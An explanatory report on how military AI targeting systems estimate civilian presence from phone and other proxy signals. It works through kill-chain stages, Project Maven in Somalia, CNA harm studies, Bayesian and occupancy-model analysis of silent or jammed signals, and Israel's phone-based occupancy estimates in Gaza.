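# Sensor Spoofing and Missing Signals of Civilian Presence in Military AI Target Recognition

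## How does a military AI system judge whether civilians are present?

Armed forces use software both to find possible targets and to estimate who else may be near them. These estimates often rely on indirect evidence. Suppose an analyst suspects that a building in a town under bombardment holds a weapons store. The software searches the area for mobile phone signals, finds none, and reports that the building is empty. Forty people could still be sheltering in the basement with their phones off, their batteries dead or the local phone mast not working. The software treated a non-detection, meaning that the sensor found no signal, as if it showed that nobody was there.

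The example is fictional, but real systems could reach the same result by the same steps. A cue is anything a system can sense or look up that bears on whether civilians are present. A phone signal is a proxy cue because it suggests that a person is present without showing the person. It is also a device emission, a radio signal that phones, Wi-Fi equipment and other electronics give off in use.

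### From sensor to strike

Militaries call the sequence that leads to an attack the kill chain. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account by the British conflict-monitoring group Airwars, follows a fictional strike through six stages, from raw sensor data to the assessment afterwards. The story is simplified, but advanced militaries already use the technology in it, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

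The system first collects drone video, satellite photographs, radar tracks of movement, and intercepted calls and messages. In the fictional case, the military has also drawn a virtual boundary around a disused community centre so that any phone crossing it raises an alert.

Detection means marking that something is present or has changed. In a fictional scenario from Airwars, a military runs its satellite images through an algorithm that looks for anomalies. Over a month, the algorithm finds twelve sites of unusual activity, and all twelve become potential targets. Algorithms of this type can be poor at distinguishing a threat from ordinary variation in what people do.

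Classification labels a shape as a truck, a crate or a person, usually with a neural network trained on images. When four people start loading trucks at the community centre, the software labels them military-aged males based on their size and gait.

Fusion then combines the separate detections into one account of what is happening. The AI ethicist Devitt (2022) gives the example of software that uses thermal imagery, location and past movements to form a theory of who is crossing an area and why. She adds that the operator needs to know where such a combination becomes unreliable. This is hard in practice because the operator may see only the combined account and not the weak source behind it.

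The next step is the civilian harm estimate, a forecast of how many civilians the strike may kill or injure. US forces call it a collateral damage estimate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool for this step demonstrated by Palantir, the company behind much of the US military's targeting software. The tool searches a circle around the proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places. The user sets the radius, picks the data sets and decides how many times to run the check. The No Strike List, a global register of certain civilian facilities, is the only source that is always included. Because that list can be out of date, Palantir sees potential in adding phone location data and recent photos or videos from social media and aid groups. A clean result therefore means that the tool found no such places in the data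 it searched, within the radius the user set.

A human gives final approval for the strike. Palantir's engineers stress that their software informs a trained targeting officer, who can confirm or reject what it finds. How useful this review is depends heavily on how much time the reviewer has. In a fictional scenario by Airwars, an analyst has three minutes, skips part of the evidence and confirms the software's rating.

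### Two questions that look like one

Recognising a military target and detecting nearby civilians are separate tasks, and a system can do the first correctly without doing the second. An enemy tank is still a tank when children are playing beside it. Their presence bears on whether an attack is lawful, but a system will not detect them by recognising tanks more accurately.

The design study *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025), from the German sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a hypothetical AI assistant that watches a divided city. The assistant recognises an enemy armoured vehicle, which then stops near a school. The operator asks whether the vehicle is now an eligible target, and the assistant answers that it is not, because of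 the school. Later the assistant detects movement around the vehicle but is too far away to identify what is moving, so it recommends sending a drone. The drone finds wounded soldiers, whom the law also protects. The assistant exists only as a design, and it depends on somebody having built a catalogue in advance that includes categories such as civilian, adolescent and wounded, as well as types of military vehicle.

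The catalogue of labelled objects is a weak point because, Devitt argues, a system will not give priority to seeing civilians if engineers spend most of their time labelling military objects and little on protected ones. Public descriptions of systems in the field do tend to focus more on finding threats than on detecting civilians. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, describing the use of computer vision "to identify where there might be threats".

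An AI system can correctly detect a vehicle without determining whether the people inside are civilians. During the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, computer vision from Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. In the published account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but there is no mention of an automated check on who was inside.

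### The cues, and what each one misses

The most direct cue is a person in view of a camera or thermal sensor. The system does not have to infer the person's presence from a device, and it can detect people who are not in any database. But this cue depends on a clear view. Airwars found in declassified Pentagon files on a strike in Kabul that "trees and courtyard overhang limited visibility angles". In Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, a strike killed a child whom the targeting team had mistaken for "an unknown heavy object". Drone operators also often zoom in on the target just before firing, which pushes anyone walking towards it out of the frame. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) lists such undetected arrivals among the leading causes of civilian harm in recent US operations. To avoid missing them, forces in Afghanistan switched to a wider view before deciding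 to engage.

Proxy cues can indicate that people are present in some places that cameras cannot see. An active phone or Wi-Fi router can reveal an occupied room behind a wall, and lights, traffic, parked cars and residents' daily movements all suggest that people live somewhere. These cues also work over large areas, which is why the Israeli military could use phone signals to estimate how many people remained in parts of Gaza. But they miss anyone who does not produce the signal. A phone count leaves out small children and people whose phones are off, and it may count a person with two phones twice. Militaries also watch who comes and goes over a period of time, which is called a "pattern of life" assessment. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that civilian activity may not show up during that period, and confirmed cases include families hiding in buildings amid heavy fighting. A family hiding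 from danger stays indoors and keeps the lights off, which suppresses the cues that would indicate their presence.

Declared cues are announcements that a person or place has protected or civilian status, such as a red cross or red crescent on a roof, a transponder that broadcasts the identity of an aircraft or ship, or an entry on a list of protected sites. They can establish what a place is for, which a camera may not reveal, but they rarely show how many people are inside, and ordinary blocks of flats don't have them. Coloured emblems are also hard to make out in infrared, which many targeting sensors use. This is one reason for current efforts to design emblems that sensors can read. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, a 2023 brief from an American research organisation, describes problems with lists of aid workers' locations, including incompatible reporting systems,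 duplicate entries, inaccuracies and delays.

Stored data, such as census figures, maps and old imagery, supply a baseline when no sensor is available. These records show who lived in a place or what a building was for when they were made, but war changes both quickly. Collateral damage estimates rely on a standard statistical model, although conflict can badly disrupt how civilians live. Lewis and Ilachinski note that militaries do not recalibrate these models against the results of actual strikes. There is also no standard process for checking whether conditions have changed between the estimate and the attack. Outdated information appears to have contributed to the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, although the school had a public website and was visible in satellite imagery. Hudson (2026) recounts the case in an opinion piece, *America's AI War Has No Civilian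 Stop Rule*, and adds that the role of AI in it remains undisclosed.

Minab appears to be a case of bad data, which is a different problem from a signal that vanishes or one that an adversary fakes. The following terms keep these apart:

- Cue loss is the disappearance of a cue, from any cause, while the people it stood for remain. A power cut that silences a neighbourhood's phones is an example.
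- Cue removal is cue loss that an adversary brings about on purpose.
- Jamming drowns a signal in interference so that a receiver cannot pick it up. It is one means of cue removal, but it can also cause cue loss by accident, for instance when troops jam phones to stop roadside bombs and silence the residents' phones as well.
- Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. It can make a crowd appear where there is none.

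An old map that shows a warehouse where a school now stands is a different problem, because no signal disappeared and nobody deceived a sensor. A newer map would correct the error but would not help when a phone network is jammed.

### CNA's study of civilian harm

The best evidence on how often militaries misjudge civilian presence comes from CNA, a nonprofit that runs the US Navy's research centre. Using a method from earlier work on friendly fire, its analysts reconstructed incidents from investigation reports, combat-system data and press accounts, then compared them to look for shared causes. For Afghanistan, they could also use a log that international forces had started in late 2008, which listed the date, place, unit, type of operation and number of civilians harmed. Lewis and Ilachinski drew on about 2,000 incidents for their 2022 study, from places including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria,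 Somalia and Yemen.

CNA's analysts found two main ways that strikes accidentally harm civilians. Either a strike on a genuine target also hits civilians nearby, or the supposed target is itself civilian. US forces in Afghanistan had assumed that the first explained the harm they caused, but misidentification accounted for about half of the incidents. This helps to explain why their early attempts to reduce casualties, between 2006 and 2008, did not work. After commanders changed their guidance in light of CNA's analysis, civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year. Even where the target was genuine, most of the harm was unexpected. The people who approved the strike had not expected civilians to be there, or had not expected the weapon to affect them.

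CNA's 2023 brief sorts the incidents into twelve pathways to harm and concludes that the civilian environment is "a blind spot for targeting". It reports that in most incidents, forces lacked some knowledge of that environment. They did not notice civilians near the target, mistook civilians for combatants, or failed to recognise humanitarian work. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) attributes this largely to priorities, since militaries put much more intelligence effort into tracking threats and their own forces than into tracking civilians. It also lists "assuming no civilians are present" among the biases that lead to harm.

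CNA's sample is large and its method careful, but it studied only recorded strikes that went wrong. Without a matching set of strikes that harmed nobody, the data cannot show how much a gap in knowledge raises the risk. The category is also very broad. It includes both misidentified civilians and unnoticed bystanders, who together make up a large part of accidental harm almost by definition, and CNA gives no percentage for "most". The published findings do not isolate missing phone signals or any other proxy cue. They make it likely that targeting has a general weakness in this area, but do not show how much of it comes from missing signals.

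### Maven in late 2026, and the dispute over Somalia

The American AI targeting system has the fullest public record of any now in use. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to have algorithms sift drone video that analysts had no time to watch. It is now the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines many data feeds for commanders. The number of users passed 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). A second official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. In March the deputy defence secretary had ordered the department to make it a program of record, which secures long-term funding. The Marine Corps extended access to authorised personnel at every level on October 1, and the Coast Guard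 included Maven in its modernisation plans in November, as Harper reported in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (2026).

Less is public about the data Maven uses. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) lists object detection from drone video, satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) adds radar and text, and mentions pattern-of-life analysis as one of the project's aims. Neither mentions phone signals. Palantir's remarks about phone location concerned data that a customer might add, so it is uncertain whether the version of Maven that US forces now run uses device emissions to judge whether a building is occupied.

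Sources disagree about whether such systems protect civilians. The systems could plausibly help, because software can monitor the edge of the frame continuously and warn of a person walking into it. Lewis and Ilachinski recommend this use, along with automatic comparison of old and new images to catch details such as extra vehicles outside a building. A Palantir spokesperson has called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". But in an investigation that Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026, Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's introduction reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

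The investigation compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven arrived at a base there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, which come from Airwars' own tracking. The last row below is derived from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
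|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have caused about 60 deaths, so the higher rate accounts for roughly 19 of the 54 additional deaths. Chance alone could explain the change in the share of strikes that were harmful, since that share is based on only about nine harmful strikes before and a little over thirty after.

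Other changes coincided with Maven's arrival. Shortly beforehand, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking officers gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Even before that, The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* recounts, the Obama administration had already widened the grounds for strikes in 2016 to include defending African troops. The comparison has no control group, and nobody outside the government knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven. The Intercept concedes that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions.

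The Somalia data do not show that Maven caused the deaths, but they weaken its supporters' more confident claims, since a large protective effect should have noticeably lowered the rate of harm unless the looser rules cancelled it out. Maven may also have increased the number of strikes by finding more targets, which was one of its purposes, without making individual strikes more dangerous. The early models performed poorly. Manson reports detection accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, though not specifically in Somalia. Today's models may do much better.

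Better data would help, but official data are limited. Airwars estimates in *US Forces in Somalia* that US action has killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, while the US military has confirmed five civilian deaths. US Africa Command has announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), and it stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

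## Why is a missing signal mistaken for an empty building?

In the fictional case of the weapons store, the software picked up no phone signals and reported an empty building while forty people sheltered in the basement. How bad that mistake was depends on how often occupied buildings emit no phone signals. We can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

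### One silent building

Suppose an analyst is judging whether a building is occupied, in a town where 60 per cent of similar buildings are. That figure is the prior, the probability of occupancy before any sensor reading. A receiver picks up a phone signal from 95 per cent of occupied buildings, which is its detection probability. It also picks one up from 5 per cent of empty buildings, perhaps because somebody left a phone behind or a neighbour's signal strayed. These numbers are illustrative, but the same steps would apply to real ones.

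Imagine 100 such buildings. Sixty are occupied, and the receiver gets a signal from 57 of them and nothing from 3. Forty are empty, and 2 of those give a stray signal while 38 give none. That makes 41 silent buildings, of which 3 have people inside, or about 7 per cent. Bayes' rule does the same sum with probabilities:

P(occupied, given silence) = (0.60 × 0.05) ÷ (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95) = 0.03 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 0.07

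In the last division, the numerator is the chance that a building is both occupied and silent, and the denominator is the chance that a building is silent for any reason.

Silence is strong evidence here because an empty building is nineteen times as likely to be silent as an occupied one. Still, 7 per cent of silent buildings are occupied, so a system that reports every silent building as "empty" is wrong about 3 in every 41. Showing the percentage on the screen would fix that. The 95 per cent figure can itself contain a more serious error.

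### The possibility of a blocked channel

The detection probability holds only while signals can reach the receiver. If the local mast has lost power or a jammer is running, the receiver picks up nothing from any building, occupied or empty, so silence carries no information and the estimate should stay at 60 per cent. Software that keeps using the old detection probability will still report 7 per cent, and nothing in the reading itself will show the error.

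An analyst will rarely know whether the channel is blocked, but can estimate the probability, s, that it is. An occupied building is silent if the channel is blocked, or if the channel works but the receiver misses the signal, so its probability of silence is s + (1 − s) × 0.05. The probability for an empty building is s + (1 − s) × 0.95. If s is 0.1, these probabilities are 0.145 and 0.955, and Bayes' rule gives a 19 per cent chance that the silent building is occupied.

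| Chance that the channel is blocked (s) | Chance that a silent building is occupied |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 60% |

Even a small value of s can raise the estimate substantially. A 6 per cent chance of a blocked channel is enough to double it. Occupied buildings are very rarely silent when the channel works, so even an unlikely fault can be the main reason for their silence.

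A system that has no such hypothesis can use only the top row. It has in effect set s to zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, no evidence can raise one that starts at zero. Any value of s is a guess, since nobody has figures for how often the phone network fails in a particular town on a particular night. But leaving s out amounts to guessing zero, which is a poor guess for a town under bombardment.

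### Twenty silent buildings

Suppose the receiver gets no signal from any of the 20 buildings in a street. If the channel works and each building's occupancy is independent of the others, each building has a 41 per cent chance of being silent. The chance that all 20 are silent is 0.41^20, or about 2 in 100 million, so at least one of the assumptions is almost certainly wrong. Software that assesses the buildings one at a time will miss this and report 7 per cent for each one.

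*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) uses a police identity parade to show that evidence can be too uniform to trust. At first, each witness who picks out the suspect strengthens the case against him. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that the parade was rigged or badly run, so that nearly everybody would pick him whether or not he was guilty, confidence in his guilt starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95 per cent. Gunn and colleagues find the same intuition in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant whom all the judges condemned went free.

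Silent buildings follow the same pattern, and a longer run of silence is weaker evidence that the buildings are empty. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the channel is blocked, and normal occupancy is the only alternative, then after one silent building the chance that it is occupied is 9 per cent. After five in a row, the chance of a blocked channel rises to 47 per cent, and the chance that any given one of the five is occupied rises to 32 per cent. After ten, the chance that any given building is occupied is 59 per cent.

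That calculation assumes that buildings fill and empty independently of one another, so it leaves out the possibility that everyone has left and the channel still works. If everyone has left, the probability that all twenty buildings are silent is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. If the channel is blocked, it is 1. The silence therefore favours a blocked channel by less than three to one, and the answer depends largely on what the analyst believed beforehand. If the two explanations seemed equally plausible, the chance of a blocked channel is now 74 per cent, and the chance that any given building is occupied is 44 per cent. If evacuation seemed ten times as plausible as a blocked channel, perhaps because residents had been ordered to leave, the chance that a given building is occupied is only 13 per cent. Any count of phones across a whole district has this ambiguity, including the Israeli military's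 estimates for Gaza.

Listening to a larger area helps somewhat. If each of 100 empty buildings has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving off a stray signal, the chance of detecting none is 0.6 per cent, so total silence would favour a blocked channel over empty buildings by about 170 to 1. But the 5 per cent figure may be wrong, and the stray signals may not be independent. An orderly evacuation in which people take their phones and switch off the electricity would also leave no signals.

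A source that does not rely on the phone channel can distinguish a blocked channel from an evacuation much better, even if it often misses people. Suppose a thermal camera detects people in only half of the occupied buildings and never raises a false alarm. If the phone channel is blocked and 60 per cent of buildings are occupied as usual, the probability that the camera finds nobody in any of the 20 buildings is just 8 in 10,000. Detecting even one person would rule out a full evacuation. This reasoning assumes that the camera's misses in one building are unrelated to its misses in the next, which would be false if everybody had gone down to the basement, where the camera would miss them.

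### When the silence depends on the people inside

So far the blockage has had nothing to do with who was in the buildings, but in war it often does. Statisticians classify missing data by cause, using a scheme that goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976). Data are missing completely at random when the cause is unrelated to them, as when a receiver drops one reading in ten by chance. They are, confusingly, called missing at random when the cause depends only on what the analyst has recorded. If the masts are down in two districts and the analyst knows which two, the other districts can still provide sound estimates.

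Data are missing not at random when the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself or on something nobody recorded. The textbook page *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a scale that fails more often with heavy objects. Families who switch off their phones because they are hiding create the same problem, since the signal is missing precisely because somebody is in the building.

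Suppose that so many residents do this that the receiver picks up a signal from only 20 per cent of occupied buildings. A building with no detected signal then still has a 56 per cent chance of being occupied, barely below the prior. Nobody has jammed anything, and a test transmission, one of the engineering remedies for a suspect channel, would find no fault. The analyst would be wrong to keep using a detection probability from calmer times.

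The readings may not reveal the mistake either. In this frightened town, with 60 per cent of buildings occupied and a detection probability of 20 per cent, the receiver gets signals from 14 per cent of all buildings. In a nearly deserted town, with 10 per cent occupied and the detection probability still at 95 per cent, it also gets signals from 14 per cent. One reading per building cannot distinguish the two towns, however many buildings the survey covers. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) shows that for some problems of this kind no algorithm will give the right answer even with unlimited data, while others can be solved if the analyst can say what caused the gaps. It also notes that almost all available statistical software assumes one of the two milder kinds of missing data.

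Work on real conflicts suggests that the milder assumptions seldom hold. Price and Ball (2014), in *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict*, compared four lists of people killed in the Syrian governorate of Tartus. All four recorded an alleged massacre in May 2013. Three showed very little violence before or after it, while the fourth showed killings rising month by month for a year beforehand. Without the fourth list, the massacre would have looked like an isolated event. Price and Ball warn that aid groups could have entered the area wrongly believing it was fairly safe. Their evidence concerns lists of deaths rather than sensors, but the error is the same, because missing records were mistaken for an absence of violence.

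Phone counts miss other people besides small children and those whose phones are off. *Mobile phone data reveal the effects of violence on internal displacement*, a study of Afghanistan, cautions that people may share a phone or stop using it, and that women and poorer people are less likely to own one. The probability of detecting occupants therefore varies between buildings. If it were 50 per cent for a house with one adult and eight small children, there would be a 44 per cent chance that the family was at home when no signal was detected.

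### What ecologists do about silent ponds

Ecologists face a similar problem when they survey animals that are easy to miss. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) developed a widely used solution, the site-occupancy model, in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*. The model estimates the detection probability from repeat visits. Suppose a volunteer visits a pond five times and hears toads only on the second and fourth visits. If no toads moved in or out, they were there throughout, and the three silent visits were misses. By pooling such records from many ponds, ecologists can estimate how often a visit fails to detect toads that are present.

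The model can then deal with the ponds where nobody ever heard a toad. If ψ is the share of ponds with toads and p is the chance of hearing them on one visit, the probability of five silent visits is

ψ × (1 − p)⁵ + (1 − ψ)

The first term covers toads that were present but missed five times, and the second covers ponds that had none. Fitting the model means finding the values of ψ and p that best match the records from all the ponds together. MacKenzie and colleagues tried it on 29 wetlands in Maryland, where volunteers listened for three minutes after sundown. They heard American toads at 10 sites, or 34 per cent, but the model's estimate of the true share was 49 per cent, with a wide margin of error. For spring peepers, which are easier to detect, the estimate was 85 per cent, barely above the 83 per cent of sites where volunteers heard them.

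Repeat visits could also distinguish the frightened town from the deserted one. In the frightened town, where residents keep their phones off most of the time, an occupied building would give a signal only on some nights, while the few occupied buildings in the deserted town would give one almost every night.

The model also distinguishes a visit that never took place from one that found nothing. If a volunteer's car breaks down on the way to the pond, the model leaves that date out of the calculation. A blocked receiver can't check for phones, so software that logs its silence as "no phones" treats a missed visit as one that found nothing. Such entries are common in ordinary databases. For *FAHES* (2018), Qahtan, Elmagarmid and colleagues checked 100 tables from public data collections by hand and found that more than half contained missing values disguised as real ones, such as a blood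 pressure of 0.

Unlike the toads in the survey, an adversary has a stake in the result. The 2002 model assumes that each site stays occupied or empty throughout, that nobody records a species that is absent, and that detection at one site is independent of detection at the others. One jammer over a street breaks the independence assumption, and spoofing creates false detections. Miller and colleagues (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, extended the model to allow for false detections, which brings it closer to the example here, where stray signals come from 5 per cent of empty buildings.

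A blockage that lasts for the whole survey is harder to correct for. The model estimates the detection probability from sites with at least one detection, so a building that an adversary silences every night looks the same as an empty one. If 60 of 100 buildings are occupied and somebody silences 30 of them throughout, the receiver picks up the other 30 on almost every visit. If there are no stray signals, the model will estimate that detection is nearly perfect and that only 30 per cent of the buildings are occupied. Listening for another month would make that wrong answer look more certain. A power cut that lasts for the whole survey causes the same error, even without an adversary.

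People also move about, which matters because a strike happens at a particular moment. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys*, a study of birds, notes the usual view that when animals move in and out of a site, estimated occupancy is higher than the share of sites occupied at any one moment. For buildings, the same error would overstate how many are occupied, which would at least favour caution.

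### Sensors that fail together

Adding sensors does less to reduce the risk of a false "empty" when one fault can silence them all. If phones, Wi-Fi routers and lit windows each have the same 95 and 5 per cent rates and fail independently, silence from all three leaves a chance of only about 1 in 4,600 that anybody is inside. All three depend on electricity, though, so a power cut can silence them together. Phones can run on batteries for a while, but they still need a working mast nearby. The table compares the estimate if the sensors fail independently with the estimate if there is a 10 per cent chance that a single power cut has silenced every sensor.

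| Sensors, all silent | Chance of occupation if they fail independently | Chance of occupation with a 10% risk of a shared power cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 15% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 19% |

A second silent sensor lowers the estimated chance that people are inside, but adding more on the same power supply does not lower it further, and no number of them can bring it below 14 per cent. The estimate even rises slightly, because ten working sensors at an empty building would produce at least one stray signal about 40 per cent of the time, so complete silence begins to suggest the power cut. Software that assumes the sensors are independent would report near-certainty that the building is empty. With three sensors, it would understate the chance that people are inside by a factor of more than 600.

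Search planners faced this problem after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board. Its two flight recorders each carried a beacon designed to emit sound underwater. Two ships listened for 31 days and detected neither. French accident investigators later asked the American company Metron to map the wreck's most likely locations, given all the failed searches. Metron had to decide how strongly the silence counted against the areas the ships had covered.

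In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) put the chance that a beacon survived the crash at 80 per cent, and the chance that a ship in range would detect a working beacon at 90 per cent. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92 per cent chance of detecting at least one. If the impact destroyed both or neither, the chance fell to 72 per cent. The team gave most weight to the second case and settled on 77 per cent. They also could not explain why aircraft had found no debris for almost a week at the start of the search, so they assigned a 70 per cent chance that most of that effort had been ineffective for some unknown reason. This figure was a subjective judgement, much like choosing a value for s.

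Even a detection probability of 77 per cent proved too high. The wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. According to the paper, each ship's track within range of a location cut that location's weight to 23 per cent of its previous value. Two tracks would cut it to about 5 per cent, even though a beacon that had already failed before the first pass would also be silent on the second. Because the team had doubts about the beacons, they also drew a map assuming that neither had worked, and the wreck lay in one of its high-probability areas. The main map was still good enough to guide the week-long search that found the wreck in April 2011. Investigators recovered one of the beacons, which gave no signal when they connected it to a fully charged battery.

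In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, Stone (2014) writes that a single calculation covering both the position of the wreck and the state of the beacons would have been better than two separate maps. Each week without a signal would then have raised the probability that the beacons had failed and lowered the probability that the wreck was in the places searched. He adds that if the beacons had worked, the ships would very probably have detected them in the first summer.

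## What happened when phone signals were used to count civilians in Gaza?

On 13 October 2023, six days after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli military told everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south. It followed their progress by tracking their phones. Officers also used phone counts to estimate how many civilians were in a particular house before bombing it. Phone counts are a reasonable way to follow a mass evacuation, but they provide very little information about how many people are in one house.

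### The evacuation map

The military showed the system to reporters within days. Newser's *Israel Is Tracking Those Fleeing Gaza*, a summary of the first New York Times report, describes a live map that coloured neighbourhoods white and red while most residents were still there. Human Rights Watch reported in September 2024 that the tool divided Gaza into 620 sectors and estimated each phone's position from the cell towers within reach. Press reports put the number of phones tracked at over a million, which would be nearly all of them, since Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war. Officers told journalists that the map informed what troops could do in an area and what weapons they would use.

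The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023) describes the control room in the Israeli city of Beersheba two months into the war. Green marked places that up to 75 per cent of residents had fled, and blue marked places in the south that held up to three times their normal population. In February 2024, an official of the military's Southern Command gave a stricter definition of green in JNS's *IDF prepares for next stages of unprecedented Gaza evacuation effort*, saying it meant that over 75 per cent had left, so ground forces could move in. He said the main purpose of the evacuations was to protect civilians.

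Aid researchers use phone records in a similar way. *Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data* (2026) describes them as a much faster way to track people displaced by a crisis than surveys. In the Philippine data used in the paper, each tower corresponds to one barangay, a small local district. Data at that scale can guide decisions about where to send food, but it is much too coarse to count the people in a building.

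### From a sector to a single house

Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, an investigation for The New York Times, explains how officers got from the map to a building. Seventeen soldiers and officials said that intelligence officers routinely used a simple model when they had nothing better. They estimated the number of working phones in each sector and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels, which gave them the share of residents still there. Then they typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its surroundings. As a formula:

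estimated occupants = prewar residents of the building × (phone use in the sector now ÷ phone use before the war)

The fraction in brackets is the share of people who stayed multiplied by the share of their phones that still work, so it doesn't separate people who left from people whose phones stopped working. Suppose ten people lived in a house and half of the sector's residents have left, so five remain. If only 40 per cent of the remaining phones have power and a connection, phone use has fallen to 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent of its old level. The formula gives 10 × 0.2 = 2 people in the house, three fewer than are there.

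Now suppose fifteen relatives have moved in, bringing the house to twenty people. The estimate is still two, because the average sector had more than 3,000 residents before the war and the relatives' few working phones barely change its total. If the relatives came from the next street, the total doesn't change at all. The table applies the formula to the same house in different circumstances.

| What happened | People in the house | Estimate |
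|---|---|---|
| Half the sector left, all remaining phones work | 5 | 5 |
| Half left, 40% of remaining phones work | 5 | 2 |
| Half left, 40% of phones work, 15 relatives moved in | 20 | 2 |
| Nobody left, 20% of phones work | 10 | 2 |
| Nobody left, the network is down | 10 | 0 |

A neighbourhood where nobody has left but most phones are dead could therefore turn green on the map.

The prewar figure can be wrong too. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the military's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. For each of the 620 blocks, the file listed population figures, civilian movements, the presence of Israeli troops and a running total of attacks. The population figures matched a census about ten years old. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, an analysis on the American law and policy site Just Security, notes that over a quarter of Gaza's people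 were born after a census that old. The error here comes from bad data rather than cue loss. Human Rights Watch could not confirm the file's purpose, but its troop positions fit mid-November 2023 and its contents resemble what reporters saw on the evacuation map.

Critics also object that small children carry no phones. If the software compares phone use with its prewar level, this gap mostly cancels out, because the children had no phones then either. It distorts the estimate only if families with children stay behind more or less often than other people. But a soldier told The Washington Post in December 2024 that his unit had to use a cruder calculation for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated the number of people in a district from a count of phones, then divided it by the number thought to live there. Gaza had roughly one mobile subscription for every two people, so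 unless the software adjusted for this, a full district would have looked half empty even with every phone working. The system showed green for a building at 25 per cent occupancy or less, and the case could then go to a commander for a decision.

Even an exact count for the sector would not show how many people are in each house. Suppose ten houses each had ten residents and 50 people remain. If they gather in two houses, with 25 in each, the model still estimates five people in all ten. Such errors mattered because an order of 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. A house with 25 people would exceed that limit, but the model's estimate of five would fall well below it.

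Three officers told Kingsley that people in Gaza did gather in this way. Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis*, which covers October 2023, fits their account. When civilians died alongside relatives, an average of at least 15 family members were killed, more than in any other conflict Airwars has documented. That average does not show how crowded a typical house was, because a strike kills more relatives in a full house than in a nearly empty one, and large families in Gaza often shared a building in peacetime.

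### Why the phones went silent

Israel cut the power lines to Gaza after the attack of 7 October. Gaza's only power station then stopped because Israel's blockade kept out fuel, and the fighting did massive damage to the telephone network. Residents could not charge their phones, and those who could often had no signal. Israel, which was counting the phones, had therefore caused part of the cue loss. The recorded causes are power cuts, fuel shortages and damage to the network, and there is no report that Hamas jammed or faked signals to mislead the count.

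*Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* (2024) reports a similar loss, measured from outside. Apple keeps a database of Wi-Fi routers' locations, which nearby iPhones help to update. Each day the researchers looked up about 300,000 routers in Gaza and a similar number in a Tel Aviv neighbourhood. After a week, 62 per cent of the Gaza routers were still in the database, against 81 per cent in Tel Aviv. After a month the figures were 28 and 76 per cent.

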